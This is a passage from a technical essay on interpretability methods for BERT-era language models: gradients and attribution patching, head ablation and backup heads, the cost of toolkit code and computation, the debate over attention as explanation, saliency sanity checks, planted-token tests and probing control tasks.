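Here $e_i$ selects the coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. The numerator is the single-input effect from earlier, for a very small change. Backpropagation computes the limit without running an altered input, but the result is the same value that ever smaller interventions would approach. A saliency map therefore belongs with the causal, per-example methods, and it measures sensitivity to tiny changes.

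People rarely want to know the effect of a tiny change. Words are discrete, so no other word is arbitrarily close to *keys*, and removing *keys* may have a very different effect from changing it slightly. As an invented example, suppose the model's confidence in *are* is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is 5 and *keys* contributes all of it. The confidence is 0.993. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.0066, so the gradient predicts that reducing $z$ from 5 to 0 will lower the confidence by about 0.03. It actually falls by 0.49, to 0.5. The gradient is correct for tiny changes, but using it to estimate the effect of removing *keys* gives a figure that is too small by a factor of about 15.

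Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out the same error for changes inside a model. If $a$ is an activation and $\delta$ is the change to it, then

$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta) - M(a)}_{\text{true effect}} = \underbrace{\nabla_a M \cdot \delta}_{\text{gradient estimate}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the output curves, so the estimate is good where the model behaves almost linearly. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the rest of the network, which responds to the change in ways that nobody can predict from the component alone. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak fit between estimated and measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates that tended to be about twice as large as the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) describes the opposite problem,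 in which gradients can miss components that matter because attention has saturated, as in the invented case.

Ebrahimi and colleagues worked within this limit. They used the gradient to rank all the possible edits quickly, then ran the classifier on the edited text to check whether the top-ranked edits worked.

Gradients can also be averaged over a dataset to measure a component's general importance. Michel and colleagues gave each attention head a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and computed the gradient with respect to that switch on each example. They averaged the absolute values so that large positive and negative effects on different sentences wouldn't cancel out. When they removed heads in order of this score, lowest first, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably.

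### An attention weight and its effect

An attention weight poses a different difficulty because it is part of the computation. A head's output for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

so the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ really does decide how much of token $j$'s value vector goes into the mixture. It would be odd to call that a coincidence. However, what token $j$ adds is $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, and this also depends on the value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5. After that, the later layers may ignore whatever the head produced.

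Clark and colleagues found that a large attention weight in BERT isn't necessarily an important one. BERT's input includes a special separator token that marks the end of a passage. It usually occurred twice among 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give each occurrence less than 1%. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to this token. But when Clark and colleagues computed gradients with respect to the attention weights, those for the separator were very small from layer 5 onwards, so slightly more or less attention to it would hardly have changed the output. They suspect that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator.

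The weight is an accurate record of one step in the calculation, but a researcher has to change it, or at least compute a gradient, to measure its effect on the output.

### The redundant head

Interventions can mislead too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model chooses the right verb form in 97% of sentences, and that head A attends from the verb position to the subject in 95% of them. Head A is then far more consistent than the best head that Clark and colleagues found for subjects and verbs in BERT. A researcher switches head A off and measures agreement accuracy again.

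| Heads switched off | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A | 97% |
| B | 97% |
| A and B | 60% |

Removing head A has no measured effect while head B is on, because B does the same job. With B off, as in the last row, removing A lowers the score by 37 points, so A does contribute to agreement. A researcher who stops after the second row may decide that the attention pattern was an illusion and that A has nothing to do with agreement. She would need another intervention to discover the mistake, because the average in the second row would stay at zero even if she tested a million sentences.

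The table doesn't show whether heads A and B both supply the subject's number all the time. B might do nothing until A fails, and removing either head alone would have zero effect in both cases. The two possibilities match an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together, each was enough to break it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, hers breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have done so only if she had missed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main heads first and then check which other components' removal has started to matter.

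Real models contain such backups. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the small version of GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. Three heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads took over, eight of which they identified. In Gong and colleagues' version, removing the three main heads lowered the preference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, later found one attention layer compensating for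 another in models trained without dropout.

The exact zero in the invented table is an exaggeration. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that many heads in later layers have imperfect backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for the share of a lost contribution that a backup restores, so a careful researcher can usually still see an effect. She would be more likely to see it if she measured the model's preference between the two verbs instead of accuracy, because the preference can shrink considerably before any answer changes. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the equivalent of both rocks hitting together in a large language model.

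The invented researcher correctly found that head A attends to subjects and that the model can do without it. But she would be wrong to infer from the attention pattern that agreement depends on A, or from the ablation that A does nothing.

### What remains of premise 3

Of the three quantities that the toolkits made easy to compute, only the attention map is both per-example and correlational. Saliency is also per-example but is causal in a limited sense, and probing accuracy is correlational but general. The toolkits therefore showed users more than associations in single sentences. Several also let users intervene on the input, for example with the word swaps in AllenNLP Interpret and the input editor in LIT.

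A narrower version of the claim holds up. As toolkits usually displayed them, none of the three quantities measures the average effect, over many inputs, of a substantial change to the model. This limit comes from the display, since Clark and colleagues aggregated attention over a corpus and Michel and colleagues used averaged gradients to decide which heads to remove. The narrower claim is enough for the streetlight argument, because premise 4 is that researchers neglected these general, causal questions.

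Critics may be objecting partly to how researchers word their conclusions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to be stronger than the method allowed. Some came from probing studies whose wording implied a causal role. Others came from activation patching studies that described a successful intervention as finding "the" circuit for a behaviour, even though other circuits might have worked as well. A toolkit that offered ablation instead of attention maps wouldn't have prevented this kind of wording.

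Testing the narrower premise also requires a survey that records whether each paper is both general and causal. If a survey reported only that 60% of papers are general and 20% are causal, the share that are both could be anywhere from none to 20%.

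## What each question cost in code and computation

According to premise 1 of the streetlight argument, toolkits made attention weights, saliency scores and probing accuracy much easier to compute and show. "Easier" can mean less code to write, less computation, or less effort to interpret the result. A method can be easy in one of these ways and hard in another. Attention maps take almost no computation, but nobody can look through 100,000 of them. Switching off an attention head for a whole dataset takes a separate run of the model on every sentence, but produces a single number.

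### What the Hugging Face library exposed

Researchers who studied BERT commonly loaded it through Transformers, a free, general library for training and running models from the company Hugging Face. Its documentation includes a page on "BERTology", a nickname for research into the inner workings of BERT and its relatives. The page lists the features Hugging Face added to BERT, GPT and GPT-2 to help this research. Users can retrieve all the hidden states, which probes take as input, and the attention weights of every head. They can also retrieve each head's output and gradients, score its importance, and remove, or "prune", it from the model.

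Pruning a head and measuring the result is an ablation, so the page offered one causal tool and two correlational ones. Hugging Face adapted these features mainly from Michel and colleagues, who had switched off heads in BERT and in a translation model. Hugging Face's 454-line example script, *run bertology*, computes the entropy of each head's attention, which measures how widely the head spreads its weights. It then scores the heads' importance and prunes the least important.

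Testing one head took far less code. In the library's source code for BERT, Hugging Face made the request for attention weights and the switch for heads two arguments of the same function. In version 4 of the library, a user who had loaded the model and prepared a sentence could type:

```python
# Attention weights
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
weights = out.attentions

# The same sentence with one head switched off
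mask = torch.ones(12, 12)
mask[4, 6] = 0
out_off = model(**inputs, head_mask=mask)
```

The mask is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head, in which 1 keeps a head and 0 turns it off. Python counts from zero, so this mask turns off the seventh head in the fifth layer. Using the cabinet sentence with *are* hidden, the user can get a causal result for one sentence by comparing the model's scores for *are* in the two outputs. Looping the code over a dataset makes the result general. The ablation takes one more line of code than reading the attention weights.

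BART and five related model families, including the Marian translation models, initially lacked the switch and got it through a separate update, Hugging Face's *Add head_mask/decoder_head_mask for BART*. In January 2026 Hugging Face dropped head masking and head pruning because, according to the *Transformers v5 release notes*, only a few old models supported them. The Chinese edition of the BERTology page, Hugging Face's *基于BERT进行的相关研究(BERTology)*, still listed pruning several versions later. But from 2019 to the end of the period, anyone who used BERT through this library had a built-in ablation tool.

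### Writing a hook

Users whose model had no head mask could write a hook, code that reads or changes an internal value while the model runs. PyTorch lets them attach one to any component of a network. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) compare ordinary PyTorch hooks with their own package, NNsight, on a small experiment with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They fix three neurons in one layer at 10 and prompt the model with "The truth is the". The altered model completes the phrase with something like *lie* instead of *truth*.

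The PyTorch version takes six lines. Two define a function that overwrites the neurons, and one attaches it to the model as a hook. The other three prepare the prompt, run the model and detach the hook. The same experiment takes three lines in NNsight, and only one of them overwrites the neurons. NNsight can also run the experiment on a remote server, which helps when a model is too large for a researcher's own machine.

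NNsight appeared after the period, so the six-line version is a better guide to what an intervention required in 2020. The six lines are quick to type, but writing them takes a good deal of knowledge about the model. To silence the same BERT head as before, a researcher has to know that BERT joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, and that the seventh head fills positions 385 to 448. She also has to find the name of the component that receives the vector. If she forgets to detach the hook, the head stays off in every later run, with no error message. She could request attention weights without knowing any of this.

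### The toolkit builders' line counts

Wallace and colleagues report how much code it takes to add a saliency method to AllenNLP Interpret. Their example, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Adding it takes about ten lines beyond the code for the simplest gradient method, about five more for the back end of the demonstration website, and one call to display the result. Applying the existing methods to a new model can require changing only one line if the toolkit already covers the task.

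The counts are low because the toolkit already handles the harder part. A gradient measures the change in a particular number, and the right number depends on the task. A sentiment classifier gives one label to a whole review, while a model that finds names in a text may give several labels to one sentence, each needing its own explanation. AllenNLP Interpret has a function for each kind of task that turns the model's prediction into a suitable target, so the rest of the code can stay the same. HotFlip, which searches for word swaps, uses a fixed table of word vectors. BERT's vectors depend on context, so the builders had to construct a table from the last layer where the vectors are still independent of context. A researcher starting from scratch would have had to solve such problems herself. Wallace and colleagues, who had a toolkit to promote, don't estimate how long that would have taken.

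Danilevsky and colleagues suggest that saliency is easy to compute even without a toolkit, because its gradients need only "a single call to auto-differentiation", which most deep learning software provides. Auto-differentiation performs backpropagation, so any framework that can train a network has it. Much of what made saliency easy to compute therefore came from PyTorch and its competitors, which were built mainly for training. The toolkits helped more with displaying saliency and attention than with computing them.

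Probing had the least ready-made code of the three. The Hugging Face library could return hidden states, but users had to write the rest themselves, including the code to match word labels to BERT's word pieces.

### The computing bill for BERT

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences and the smaller BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The natural unit of computation is a forward pass, which is one run of the model on one sentence. Each pass produces the attention weights of all 144 heads, so 1,000 passes produce 144,000 attention maps.

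Saliency adds one backward pass per sentence to compute the gradients. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so running saliency on 1,000 sentences takes about as much compute as 3,000 forward passes.

A researcher who ablates each of a model's 144 heads separately has to run every sentence again for each head. For 1,000 sentences, that takes 144,000 forward passes on top of the 1,000 unaltered ones. Activation patching scales the same way. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the number of forward passes as $O(nk)$ for $n$ inputs and $k$ components, so it grows in proportion to $n$ times $k$.

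One head can hide the loss of another, so she may want to remove them two at a time:

$$\binom{144}{2} \times 1{,}000 = \frac{144 \times 143}{2} \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}296{,}000$$

Testing the removal of every set of three heads would take 487 million passes. Testing every possible combination would take $2^{144}$ passes per sentence, a 44-digit number. Michel and colleagues called such a search "impractical" and instead removed heads in order of importance score.

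They also timed the smaller BERT. On a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card made for gaming, it processed about 125 examples a second in batches of 64. Their examples were pairs of sentences, so single sentences would probably run somewhat faster. At that speed the bill looks like this:

| Question | Cost in forward passes | Time | What there is to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does each head attend? | 1,000 | 8 seconds | 144,000 maps |
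| Which words is each prediction sensitive to? | 3,000 | 24 seconds | 1,000 shaded sentences |
| What happens without each head? | 144,000 | 19 minutes | 144 scores |
| What happens without each pair of heads? | 10.3 million | 23 hours | 10,296 scores |
| What happens without each feed-forward neuron? | 36.9 million | 3.4 days | 36,864 scores |

Ablating every head takes 144 times as much computation as getting the attention maps, but it still finishes within a lunch break. Running the examples one at a time would process only 17 a second and take about two hours and twenty minutes. For studying single heads of the smaller BERT, then, computing time isn't much of a reason to prefer attention maps. It becomes a serious reason for pairs of heads, for individual neurons, and for larger models, which have more components and take longer over each pass.

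### Gradients as a shortcut

Attribution patching can reduce the work for the rows that require the most computation by using gradients. Nanda explains it with two prompts that differ in one name. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the answer is *Mary*. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is *John*. Ordinary activation patching copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, with a separate run for each activation patched.

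Attribution patching runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, saving all the activations. One backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives the gradient for every activation. Multiplying an activation's gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted values estimates the effect of patching it. After these three passes, testing any number of activations takes only multiplication and addition.

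Nanda calculates how much computation attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. With a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold saving. For BERT's heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, attribution patching would take the equivalent of 4,000 passes instead of 144,000, or half a minute instead of 19 minutes. Few people would change their research plans for that saving, but for the feed-forward neurons the method would take half a minute instead of 3.4 days.

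Nanda developed the technique with colleagues at Anthropic, and *AtP* dates it to 2022. But the importance score that Michel and colleagues used in 2019 relies on the same approximation. Ablating a head changes its output from $h$ to zero, a change of $-h$. Multiplying that change by the gradient of the model's loss $L$, its measure of error, gives $-h \cdot \nabla_h L$ as the estimated effect, and the score averages the absolute value of this estimate over a dataset. Hugging Face's example script computed the score, so from early on its users could estimate the importance of every head over many inputs with roughly the computation needed for one saliency map per sentence. In the pruning experiments, removing heads in order of this estimate even worked better than removing them in order of their measured individual effects.

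The estimates can be badly wrong, as comparisons with exact patching have shown. Nanda found them decent for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one head, and poor for a token's whole hidden state. He recommends using them to find promising candidates, then checking those with exact patching.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a given prompt, the estimates for many components are off in the same direction. They therefore patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and shift all the unchecked estimates by that amount. They use the rest of the budget to check the largest estimates. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget to check the largest estimates.

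A component's errors also tend to be similar across prompts for the same task. By learning these errors from a few prompts, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error in average effects on a factual completion task by 75% to 79%. They project that this correction will save more computation than it requires within a few thousand prompts, so it is most useful for general causal questions on large datasets. It came several years too late to affect how researchers used BERT.

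### Making sense of the output

Looking at each of the 144,000 attention maps for five seconds would take 200 hours. In practice, a researcher would look at a few or write code to summarise them, as Clark and colleagues did when they tested which heads track grammatical relations.

BertViz made it easier to inspect a model's attention on a single sentence. Its overview shows all the heads at once, so a user can spot visual patterns, such as the cross-hatching of heads that link two sentences, and click on a head to enlarge it. Vig demonstrates another view with two prompts about a doctor who asks a nurse a question. In one head, *She* attends strongly to *nurse*, while *He* attends more to *doctor*. Vig takes this as a sign that the model may encode gender bias. Each picture is quick to grasp, but every new pair of prompts takes as long to examine as the first, and after twenty pairs the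 user still has only an impression of how common the pattern is. Of everything the toolkits made easier, this reading of single examples comes closest to what the streetlight argument describes.

Michel and colleagues fit the ablation scores for 96 heads into one small table. Most of the changes are tiny, such as 0.05 in a translation score of 36.05, so the researchers resampled the test set 1,000 times to find the few that were larger than chance would produce. The user gets a general causal result that is easy to report, but no sentence to look at and no hint of what any particular head does, so a newcomer could understandably prefer the lines in BertViz.

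Saliency results can also be aggregated over many examples, and Wallace and colleagues note that AllenNLP Interpret can run in batches without its display for people who want to do this. Those users had to decide in advance what to count, while users of the website only had to enter a sentence.

### Causal features in the early toolkits

One objection is that the toolkits also included causal tools. The table below lists the main examples, along with the Hugging Face library.

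| Software | What the user could change | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq-Vis (2018) | The attention; the words in the translation | One sentence |
| AllenNLP Interpret (2019) | Words in the input, through HotFlip and input reduction | One sentence |
| Transformers (from 2019) | Attention heads, through masking and pruning | One sentence or a dataset |
| LIT (2020) | Words in the input, by hand or automatically | One sentence or a dataset |

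Input reduction deletes as many words as it can without changing the model's prediction. When Wallace and colleagues applied it to a model that labels names, the words *in downtown* were enough to keep a location label. The reduced sentence usually makes no sense to a person, but the model has run on it, so the result is causal evidence that the remaining words are sufficient for that prediction.

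LIT's range was wider. Users could edit a sentence themselves or have the software generate variants, for example by translating it into another language and back, swapping words from a list, or using HotFlip, and then see accuracy figures for any group of examples. Tenney and colleagues used LIT to test a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. Their test set, Winogender, repeats the same sentences with different pronouns. For occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model correctly linked male pronouns to the worker in 83% of cases and female pronouns in only 37.5%. Because the comparison covers many sentences and deliberately varies the pronoun, it answers a general, causal question about the model's behaviour. Anyone who had loaded the model and data into LIT could get the answer by clicking.

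By 2020, toolkits let researchers answer causal questions about a model's input with little code or computation, but causal questions about its internals took more code. Tenney and colleagues concede that LIT, which they designed to work with any framework, needs more code for methods that manipulate parts of the model. AllenNLP Interpret could alter words in the input but had no option to turn off attention heads. Researchers who wanted to copy an activation from one run into another had to write hooks.

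The 2019 version of BertViz displayed attention but did not let users modify it. Vig cites three earlier attention tools, including Seq2Seq-Vis, that already allowed this, and he lists a similar feature for BertViz as future work. A BertViz user who wanted to know whether a suspicious head mattered had to leave the tool and write code.

With BERT, that code was the three-line head mask. This is a problem for the streetlight argument, because the ablation took about as much code as getting the attention weights, and well under half an hour of computing for all 144 heads. If researchers still chose attention far more often, the amount of code and computation can't be the main reason. Many may not have known about the mask. It was an optional parameter, explained on a documentation page, that had no effect unless someone set it, while BertViz displayed attention for anyone who pasted in a sentence.

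## What attention weights, saliency and probing accuracy can show

Someone who pastes a sentence into BertViz sees thick lines to some words and thin lines to others, and will probably assume the thick lines lead to the words that mattered. From 2018 onwards, researchers tested assumptions like this for all three quantities in premise 3. They nearly always did so by intervening, whether by scrambling attention weights, overwriting trained parameters with random numbers, planting false clues in training data or erasing information from hidden states. The results matter for premise 3 because an attention map that reliably explained one prediction would be limited but sound, whereas an unreliable one would not explain even that prediction.

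### Scrambled attention

People treated attention as an explanation long before BertViz. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues built a translation model with attention and published pictures showing which source words it attended to for each translated word. By 2016, Jiwei Li and colleagues were calling attention an important way to explain how neural models work.

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. Byron Wallace (not the Wallace who built AllenNLP Interpret) had presented attention as a source of interpretability in an earlier paper. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards, with a single attention layer on top. The layer gives each token's hidden state one weight, and the model classifies the text from the weighted average. They trained it on film reviews, news, tweets, hospital records,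 question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace first compared each token's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: a gradient, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the token. They scored how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Agreement between attention and gradients averaged only 0.37 for IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect that the LSTM lowers agreement because it mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state, so a large weight on the hidden state at *waste* may reflect other words too.

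Next they shuffled the attention weights at random. In one negative film review that ends by complaining about "a waste of time", the model attended mostly to *waste*, but 100 random shuffles changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. Finally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that concentrated on *was* and gave the same answer. For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the originals as the measure allows.

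Some arithmetic explains why this was so easy. If $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $\theta$ is the classifier's own set of weights, the score for the text is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\theta \cdot h_j)$$

Each token has its own score, $\theta \cdot h_j$, and attention only sets the weights used to average these scores. Suppose three tokens have scores of −8, −4 and 0. Splitting the attention equally between the first and third tokens gives an average of −4, and so does putting all of it on the second. The two heat maps highlight entirely different tokens, but the prediction is the same.

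The hospital records were a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shifting its attention did change the output, probably because the prediction depended on a few strongly indicative words.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently gave attention an easier test. They checked only whether it correctly ranked the hidden states by importance, regardless of how those states related to the original words. In trained classifiers with five or ten categories, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so attention contains some information about importance. But in their main recurrent models, for at least 84% of documents, neither removal changed the classification.

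They then removed weights in descending order until the classification changed. With a good ranking, this would take only a few removals. They tried the same with a ranking by gradient that ignored the size of the attention weights. In all 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models that didn't mix information, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the LSTM. Many documents also needed so many removals that even a perfect ranking would have been a poor explanation.

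### What a fair test requires

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within six months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, and could do so separately for each review. No trained model had produced the resulting weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that attention might offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

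They proposed several conditions for a fair test. One was that attention has to matter to the model, so they retrained each classifier with equal weights on every token. On AG News, a set of news articles, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. They dropped this dataset, since attention can't explain much in a model that works about as well without it. On the diabetes dataset, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

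Judging alternative attention weights also requires knowing how much the weights normally vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier from eight random starting points. On the diabetes records, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied considerably between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights there seem less remarkable.

The alternative weights should also come from a working model. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained rival models, each with one set of parameters for the whole dataset, to match the original's predictions while attending to different tokens. They succeeded on IMDb, where the rival scored 0.906 and its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. But its attention was much closer to the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found.

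In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the alternative weights were useful. They put the weights into a simple network that processes one word at a time and so depends on them to identify the important words. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a set of the alternative weights. On the anaemia records, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

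So learned attention does reflect something about which words matter, but this doesn't show that the word with the largest weight caused the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computed. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations and concede that their rival models should worry anyone looking for faithful ones. A researcher who wants to know whether BERT relied on *keys* needs a faithful explanation.

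Later work narrowed both sides' claims. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that a rival model that must repeat the original's mistakes will probably learn similar attention, so the test favours attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different attention on question answering and inference. The case against attention may therefore be strongest for text classification, where attention is least necessary.

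Most of the models in this debate had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, while BertViz and exBERT displayed the 144 heads of BERT. The numerical results therefore can't be applied to BERT, but the reason for the problem still holds, because a Transformer also mixes information between tokens at every layer. Clark and colleagues' finding about BERT's separator token suggests that large weights can mislead there as well.

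### Why anyone used attention

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) note that most papers using attention to explain predictions had the same goal, to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and the same unstated user, the model's developer. Saliency methods already existed for that purpose. A gradient takes into account the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight reflects one step. Researchers even judged attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova wonder why they didn't simply use the gradients.

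Bastings and Filippova note that a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass, so the effort of computing gradients doesn't explain why researchers used attention instead. They say attention is attractive because it is easy to extract and happens to supply one weight per token, which makes the weights look like a ready-made answer. If that was the attraction, it came from the design of the networks and owed little to toolkits, which counts against premise 2. But this is a position paper, and Bastings and Filippova inferred researchers' motives from published work without asking them.

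They don't object to studying attention for its own sake, and cite Michel and colleagues' work on attention heads as a good example. Researchers still measure attention, but more cautiously. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes produce a word despite an instruction not to. Where the pull towards the banned word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper treats attention as a record of routing, which doesn't directly indicate what information the model uses. These figures are averages over heads, so a difference in a single head could have gone unnoticed.

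### Saliency maps of an untrained network

Bastings and Filippova recommended saliency in general but no particular method. They had reason to be careful, because some popular methods had already failed a basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed saliency maps for image classifiers, then replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned.

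They also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a second network until it memorised more than 95% of them. A useful saliency map should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, failed because its maps hardly changed when random values replaced the model's parameters. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

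Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. The bird remained visible partly because both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel, which has the value zero, stays blank whatever the gradient is. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the randomised network's map for a real explanation.

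Adebayo and colleagues did not test text, which has no visual edges for a saliency map to trace, but readers can be misled by highlighted text in a similar way. A highlight on *waste* in a bad review looks right because the reader knows what the word means, and it would look just as right if the network had learned nothing.

A map that passes these tests depends on the parameters but can still pick out the wrong words. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used test images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed this version of the test, so its original failure depended partly on the data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) came closer to the original result, at least for images, where the maps from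 every method that left backpropagation unmodified changed when the parameters were randomized. The test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to the maps of a new kind of image classifier.

### Planted clues in text

The more informative experiment for text came three years later. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) began by using the LIT toolkit to display four saliency methods side by side for one sentence from a film review. One method gave the word *eastwood* the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the model associated actors' names with good reviews could have found evidence for or against the idea, depending on which method they chose.

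To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues needed a model whose predictions they could already explain. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the labels by a simple rule. In the easiest version, one token meant a positive label and another a negative one. In a harder version, a token affected the label only if a second one was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. They added these texts to the original datasets, making each 20% larger, and trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on the combined data.

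Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts with planted tokens, their accuracy was at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important ones, and a good saliency method should rank them at the top. The researchers measured this with precision. If a text has two planted tokens and only one is among the two highest-scoring tokens, precision is 0.5.

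The table below gives the lowest and highest precision across nine combinations of dataset and rule. LIME fits a simple model to copies of the text with some words hidden.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from masked or unknown words | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
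| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest method was easily the best for BERT but did much worse on the LSTM. Some researchers had dismissed it because it can't separate words that support a prediction from words that oppose it. A method that succeeded on an easy rule could also do poorly on a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient times input always found a single planted token, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when two tokens had to appear together.

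Small choices in the code also affected results. A gradient has hundreds of components per token, and software has to turn them into one score. Users who accept a toolkit's default may never learn that there is more than one way to do this. Averaging the components instead of taking the gradient's length cut precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel. Another research team had used averages to search for planted words in one of the same datasets and found them only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging.

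Each of these results comes from a single training run on English texts with two possible labels, and planted tokens are much cruder than most of what a language model learns. The results still give a fair idea of how far to trust a highlighted sentence. In AllenNLP Interpret's *nurse* example, the highlight on *her* is a reason to suspect that the pronoun mattered, but how strong a reason depends on the model, the method and the settings. Replacing *her* with *his* and running BERT again would give better evidence, and takes a few seconds.

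### Nonsense tags

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself instead of extracting the answer from the hidden states. Even when the probe does find information in the hidden states, the model may not use it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the first problem by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For instance, *cabinet* might always be a preposition. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent such tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

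They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT, using nearly 40,000 training sentences. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted components of the hidden state, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones:

$$\text{selectivity} = 97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$$

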